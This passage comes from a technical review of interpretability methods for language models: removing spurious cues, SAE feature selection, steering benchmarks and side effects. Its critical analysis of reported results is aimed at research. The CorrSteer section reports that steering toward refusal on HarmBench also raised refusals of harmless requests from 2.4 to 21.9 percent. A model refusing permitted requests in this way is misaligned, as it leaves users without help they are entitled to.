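Entanglement is the absolute cosine similarity of the two probe directions. It differs from the accuracy of a cue probe, because the cue can be easy to detect even when the directions are at right angles. It also depends on the data used to train the probes. In the example with two coordinates and random variation, least-squares probes have an entanglement of 0.38 when trained on the correlated biographies and 0 when trained on balanced ones.

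Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data containing one of three cues. The cues were capital letters in negative movie reviews, speaker labels in movie reviews ("Speaker 1" for positive, "Speaker 2" for negative), and word overlap in MultiNLI. Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 93.2 percent without the capitalization rule and 49.0 percent when 99 percent of the training reviews followed it. Gemma's fell from 91.8 to 60.2 percent.

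Singh then added a penalty during fine-tuning that discourages the model from aligning the concept and cue directions in its last layer. The results, for larger training sets in which 99 percent of the examples followed the cue, are accuracies on test data where the cue gives no help:

| Cue | Llama: ordinary | Llama: with penalty | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 69.6% | 79.6% | 61.2% | 71.2% |
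| Word overlap | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker label | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 88.0% |

Singh concludes that the penalty helps when concept and cue are entangled, but not when they are nearly separate, as with the speaker label. A method that reweights misclassified training examples had little effect on capitalization, in one case because the first version of Llama made only 7 mistakes in 10,000 examples.

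These results need replication before anyone relies on them. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be very unlikely in real training runs. The main results use a single random seed, and the plots meant to show other seeds are labeled "illustrative". The diagnostic claim is also doubtful. In the plots of Llama's training, entanglement ranges from roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for the speaker label and from 0.10 to 0.15 for word overlap, so the measure doesn't clearly distinguish the cue for which the penalty failed from one for which it worked.

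### Removing a concept while the model learns

LEACE and SHIFT edit the activations of a model that has already been trained. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, intervene earlier. As Yoo and Skapars describe the method, it uses automatic descriptions in ordinary language to identify concepts in the activations and ablates them during fine-tuning. This reduced misaligned behavior.

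The timing matters because fine-tuning can change how the model computes its answer. If an unwanted direction is unavailable throughout training, the model can't use it to lower its loss, so it is more likely to learn another solution. That solution could still rely on the spurious cue if the model also represents the cue in another direction. SHIFT's optional last step follows similar logic but retrains only the probe.

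### What each method needs

The methods differ most in where they get the information that the training labels lack.

| Method | Information about the cue | Information about the concept | Data from the new situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, LEACE | Labels | None | None |
| SPLICE | Labels | Labels | None |
| LEACE within concept labels | Labels, with every combination present | Labels | None |
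| Search over principal components | None | Labels from the training situation | Labels |
| Principal components chosen by a judge | Judgment of relevance | Labels from the training situation | None |
| Penalty on unintended SAE features | Judgment of relevance | Labels | None |
| Entanglement penalty | Labels for the probe examples | Labels | None |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Judgment of relevance | Training data for the task | None |

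Someone who has only the ambiguous set can't use the methods that need cue labels, because the gender labels in that set are identical to the profession labels. They could use LEACE if they had gender labels on other texts in which gender is unrelated to profession. The search over components needs labeled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used, and a researcher who has those can train a new probe on them instead.

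Methods based on a judgment of relevance can, like SHIFT, start from the ambiguous set, but they have the weakest guarantees. LEACE provably prevents linear classifiers from recovering a cue on the data used to fit it, whereas a language model may miss a cue or rate it incorrectly. A labeled set with a few female professors and male nurses, even one too small for training, could be used to check whether choices based on these judgments had made the classifier better or worse.

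## Does a feature that detects a concept also steer the model towards it?

The directions that probes and sparse features use to read activations can also steer a model, changing what it writes. But many directions that detect a concept well hardly steer at all, so steering with a good toxicity detector may not make the model write toxic text. A direction can steer successfully while also pushing the model towards a spurious cue, so successful steering doesn't reliably confirm that a feature is labeled correctly, though some researchers treat it as confirmation.

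### Good detectors that steer badly

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, which come from published descriptions of SAE features. For detection, each method scores passages that a language model wrote with or without the concept. For steering, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept at various steering strengths. Five of the instructions serve to choose the strength and the other five to measure the result. A judge, also a language model, rates each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept (*C*), following the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

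3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that is all about baseball but ignores the question scores zero. The table gives averages over two sizes of Gemma 2 and two layers of each.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
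| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept in labeled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, scored 0.615 on steering, far above the SAE features, whether or not they were chosen this way. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so the detection test was easy to pass using word cues.

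A small example shows how a probe can detect a concept well but steer badly. Suppose the concept moves only the first coordinate of the activation, by 1, while some unrelated variation moves the first and second coordinates by equal amounts. The best probe direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the unrelated variation. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also changes the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect. The difference in means between texts with and without the concept is (1, 0), so adding it changes only the first coordinate.

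An SAE uses separate vectors to detect a concept and to steer towards it. Its encoder computes how strongly a feature fires, and its decoder holds the direction that steering adds. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. Ranking features by how they fire on labeled texts tests only the encoder.

### Input features and output features

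Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the poor steering results of SAEs partly on the choice of features. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the input text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes.

To tell them apart, they first find out which words a feature promotes. They multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token, a technique known as the logit lens, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Call this list *L*. They then take up to 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly and collect the token with the highest activation in each. If *T* is the set of these tokens, then

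input score = (number of tokens in *T* that are also in *L*) / (number of tokens in *T*)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They find the token from *L* that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next word. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p* and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens, then

*P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) *p*

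output score = *P* with steering − *P* without steering

In practice, the rank hardly affects the score. In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, being ranked 1,000th lowers *P* by only 0.4 percent. The output score is therefore close to the probability that the model gives to one of the feature's own words when the feature is amplified. Computing it takes one extra run of the model.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering produced nothing about the word, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

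Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In random samples from every layer, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the opposite. Features with two high scores often promoted words that go with their main word rather than the word itself. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

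Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test from *AxBench* on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original *AxBench* result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

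Arad and colleagues report that filtering improved the score two- to threefold, which is about right if the baseline is the original result. But their own run without the filter also scored much higher than the original, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent. Compared with that run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

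When the filter discards a feature, it also discards that feature's concept, so the filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the figures for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. The output score is good at predicting which features will steer, but the table doesn't show that SAEs can steer nearly as well as LoRA towards a concept chosen in advance.

### Can firing frequency select steering features after all?

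Jørgensen and Hansen selected features mainly by how often they fire, and these features steered surprisingly well. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and post, they computed the share of the post's tokens on which the feature fired, and predicted a tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They scored each pair of feature and tag with a version of F1 that counts false alarms as though only one post in 1,000 had the tag. If *t* is the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, this score is

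2*t* / (2*t* + 999*f* + 1 − *t*)

With *t* = 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent gives a score of 0.09, and a rate of 0.01 percent gives 0.63. Features that almost never fire without the tag therefore rank much higher. Jørgensen and Hansen also required a minimum output score, then kept the best 50 pairs from each forum.

On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. This seems to contradict *AxBench*, where the best detectors steered no better than the others. One likely reason is that *AxBench* required a feature for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches. Prompting also scored higher on their topics, which suggests the topics were easier. The method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

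### CorrSteer: selecting features by task success

A developer may care less about a particular topic than about whether the model gives correct or safe answers. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, select features for this purpose in four steps:

1. The model answers a set of training questions. For each answer, they record whether it succeeded and how strongly every SAE feature fired on the tokens that the model generated. For longer answers, they usually take each feature's maximum.
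2. They compute the correlation between each feature's strength and success, and choose the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer.
3. They set the steering strength of each chosen feature to its average activation on the successful answers, and add its direction while the model writes.
4. In the pruned version, they steer with each feature alone on separate validation questions. They keep the feature only if accuracy is higher than without steering.

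Using generated tokens matters because a feature that fires on the question may reflect only the question's topic. On Gemma-2 2B, steering with one feature per layer raised accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 52.2 to 55.5 percent. The share of harmful HarmBench requests that the model refused rose from 46.6 to 73.8 percent. On math word problems, accuracy fell from 54.4 to 40.3 percent and varied widely between runs. With pruning, it fell only to 53.1 percent.

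The last step can remove a feature that correlates with success but doesn't contribute to it. Suppose a model is better at biology than at law. A feature for biological terms then correlates with correct answers, but amplifying it doesn't help the model answer either kind of question, so validation removes it. The step works only if the validation set is large enough. Based on the reported split, HarmBench had about 12 validation requests, so one changed answer could decide whether a feature stayed. The pruned version's refusal rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points.

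Validation can't remove a cue that itself raises the score. On MMLU, Gemma often answered with something other than the letters A to D. Several of the selected features concern formatting, and a feature that makes the model answer with a letter raises accuracy without adding knowledge. In one run, forcing the unsteered model to choose a letter raised its accuracy from 52.2 to 55.4 percent, while steering reached 56.3 percent. When Cho and colleagues removed the formatting features, steering with the rest reached 55.1 percent. They take this as evidence that format explains little of the gain, but it is no better than forcing a letter, so the remaining features may also have worked largely by improving the format.

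The same problem occurs with refusals. A refusal counts as success on HarmBench, so a feature that makes the model refuse everything passes validation. To measure this, Cho and colleagues also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous. In one run at normal steering strength, refusals rose from 46.4 to 60.4 percent on harmful requests and from 2.4 to 21.9 percent on harmless ones. The increase was larger on the harmless requests, although Cho and colleagues call the result a targeted improvement. A validation set that included both kinds of request, and counted refusing a harmless one as a mistake, could reject such a feature.

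### Newer ways to select features

The output score favors features that promote their own words. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, instead look for features that change the model's predictions in any way. They take the *k* most likely next tokens, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, and compute what they call token confidence:

*C*ₖ = −(1/*k*) Σⱼ log *p*ⱼ

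They amplify one feature at a time and select those that change *C*ₖ the most in either direction. They describe a lower value as more confident, but the formula can give a higher value when the model is more confident. With three tokens, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while equal probabilities give 1.10. This doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change.

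Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured steering in the same way as *AxBench*:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.52 percent over the output score. The averages in the table imply improvements of 41, 37 and 13 percent, so the larger figure may come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs. They also tried several groups of high-ranking features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which could inflate the improvement if they measured it on the same answers they used to choose the group.

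*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) addresses feature splitting. Its method works down any existing ranking of features from the top. For each feature it selects, it adds the features with the most similar directions from a larger pool of candidates, even if they rank much lower. It gives less similar neighbors less weight.

Liu and colleagues added this step to four selection methods, on three tasks and two models. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations, typically by about one percentage point. For a method that selects features by the difference in firing frequency, success at making Llama-2-7B's text less toxic rose from 73.1 to 74.6 percent. The largest gain, from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, was on the same task for a method that uses mean activation differences.

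Adding neighbors can't correct a bad initial choice, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For the toxicity task on Gemma-2-2B, the five features with the largest mean differences included one for anger and one for vulgar sexual language, but also one described as "medical test results and their implications". One of the neighbors the method added to this feature responds to punctuation marks. If the medical feature just happened to differ between the toxic and harmless examples, adding its neighbors may strengthen a misleading cue.

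### Predicting side effects

Steering can change more than the intended concept, and testing thousands of features for side effects takes a lot of computation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tried to predict these side effects without steering. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured stability, which is how consistently a feature changes the model's predictions across texts, and collateral spread, which is how many features in a later layer change along with it.

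A rough calculation suggests why geometry should matter. If steering adds α*v* to the activation, a later feature *j* changes by about α(*g*ⱼ · *v*), where *g*ⱼ is the direction in which *j* is most sensitive. A steering direction that overlaps with many of these *g*ⱼ will therefore disturb many features. This estimate does not depend on how often the steered feature fires.

Duan trained regressions on different information about features and compared how well they ranked held-out features by their measured side effects. One regression used only firing frequency. Another combined the geometry of the feature's directions, how it fires together with other features, and how strongly its direction affects the scores of output tokens. The combined regression's rank correlation with the side effects was higher than the frequency regression's by 0.39 on GPT-2-small, 0.42 on Pythia-70M, 0.19 on Gemma-2-2B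 and 0.45 on Llama-3.1-8B. A regression on geometry alone also did better than the frequency regression on all four models, by a smaller margin.

Choosing features by their predicted side effects helped in different ways on different models. On GPT-2-small, features that the regression predicted would be clean had more stable effects and less collateral spread than those it predicted would be messy. On Pythia-70M only stability clearly improved, and on the other two models only collateral spread did. The best single predictor also varied between models, so a rule fitted to one may not suit another.

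These results are for weak steering. Duan added each direction with a strength of 1 in the main experiments, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen set features to strengths between 100 and 575 on a larger Gemma model. When Duan doubled the strength on GPT-2-small, the advantage in collateral spread weakened. Counting changed features also doesn't show whether the text got worse.

### When a direction steers towards the cue as well

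None of these selection rules solves the problem of the ambiguous set. In the earlier example, the difference in means between male professors and female nurses was (2, 4), with profession as the first coordinate and gender as the second. Adding it pushes the model towards "professor" and twice as far towards "man". In a balanced set, both professions have the same average gender coordinate, so the difference is (2, 0).

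| Text before steering | Activation | After adding (2, 4) | After adding (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a female nurse | (−1, −2) | (1, 2), male professor | (1, −2), female professor |
| About a female professor | (1, −2) | (3, 2), male professor | (3, −2), female professor |

Two steering directions can be equally good at turning a nurse's biography into a professor's but differ in how often they also change the person's gender. A judge who rates only whether the text describes a professor would miss this difference. Suppose a researcher uses each direction to steer 100 continuations of biographies of female nurses, and 80 describe a professor in both cases. If 70 of the continuations switch to "he" with the first direction and 3 with the second, only the first has a strong gender component. Biographies of female professors provide an even simpler test, because the profession is already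 right and any change of gender is a side effect.

The starting texts should state the person's gender. Otherwise, a model that learned from its training text to associate professors with men may write "he" even when the direction represents only profession. The researcher should also compare the two directions at strengths that produce the same number of professors, since weak steering may leave the pronouns unchanged only because it has little effect on the text.

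Real data can produce similarly mixed directions even when the correlation isn't perfect. For example, the concept vectors of Xenos and colleagues pointed mostly towards a topic. Sparse features can have a related problem. If frequency-based selection picks a feature for male pronouns as the best "professor" feature, steering with it may produce more text about men and only occasionally text about a professor.

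### What does successful steering prove?

Steering tests whether adding a feature's direction changes what the model writes. A classifier needs the feature to fire when the concept is present in ordinary text, which steering doesn't test. Steering may also produce text about the concept indirectly. A feature for "Dear Professor" could make a model write about universities without representing the profession, much as amplifying a feature for "wait" could lengthen a model's reasoning.

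A clear description doesn't guarantee good steering either. Across their 90 SAEs, Wang, Hu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.30 between how well a language model could describe the features and how well they steered, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65 percent of the time. SAEs with more interpretable features didn't gain more from selection by token confidence (correlation −0.07).

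A failed steering test is equally weak evidence against a feature. The feature for "primary" fires strongly on its word, but amplifying it barely makes the model more likely to write that word. Steering can also fail because the steering strength is wrong or because the direction has little effect on later layers. A developer who only wants to classify texts has no reason to discard an accurate feature because it doesn't steer the model.

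Successful steering may not confirm that a feature's label is correct, although Jørgensen and Hansen argue that it would, and that it would rule out a quirk of the dataset. In one of their examples, they steered a model with a feature labeled "cavalry" while it explained the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat", and the model wrote about a hungry horse. The judge gave this no credit for cavalry, which Jørgensen and Hansen count as the judge's mistake because horses are closely related to the label. But posts about cavalry usually mention horses, so the feature may detect horses instead. Testing it on texts about racehorses and about modern cavalry units that use tanks would help to show which of the two it detects, but more steering would not.
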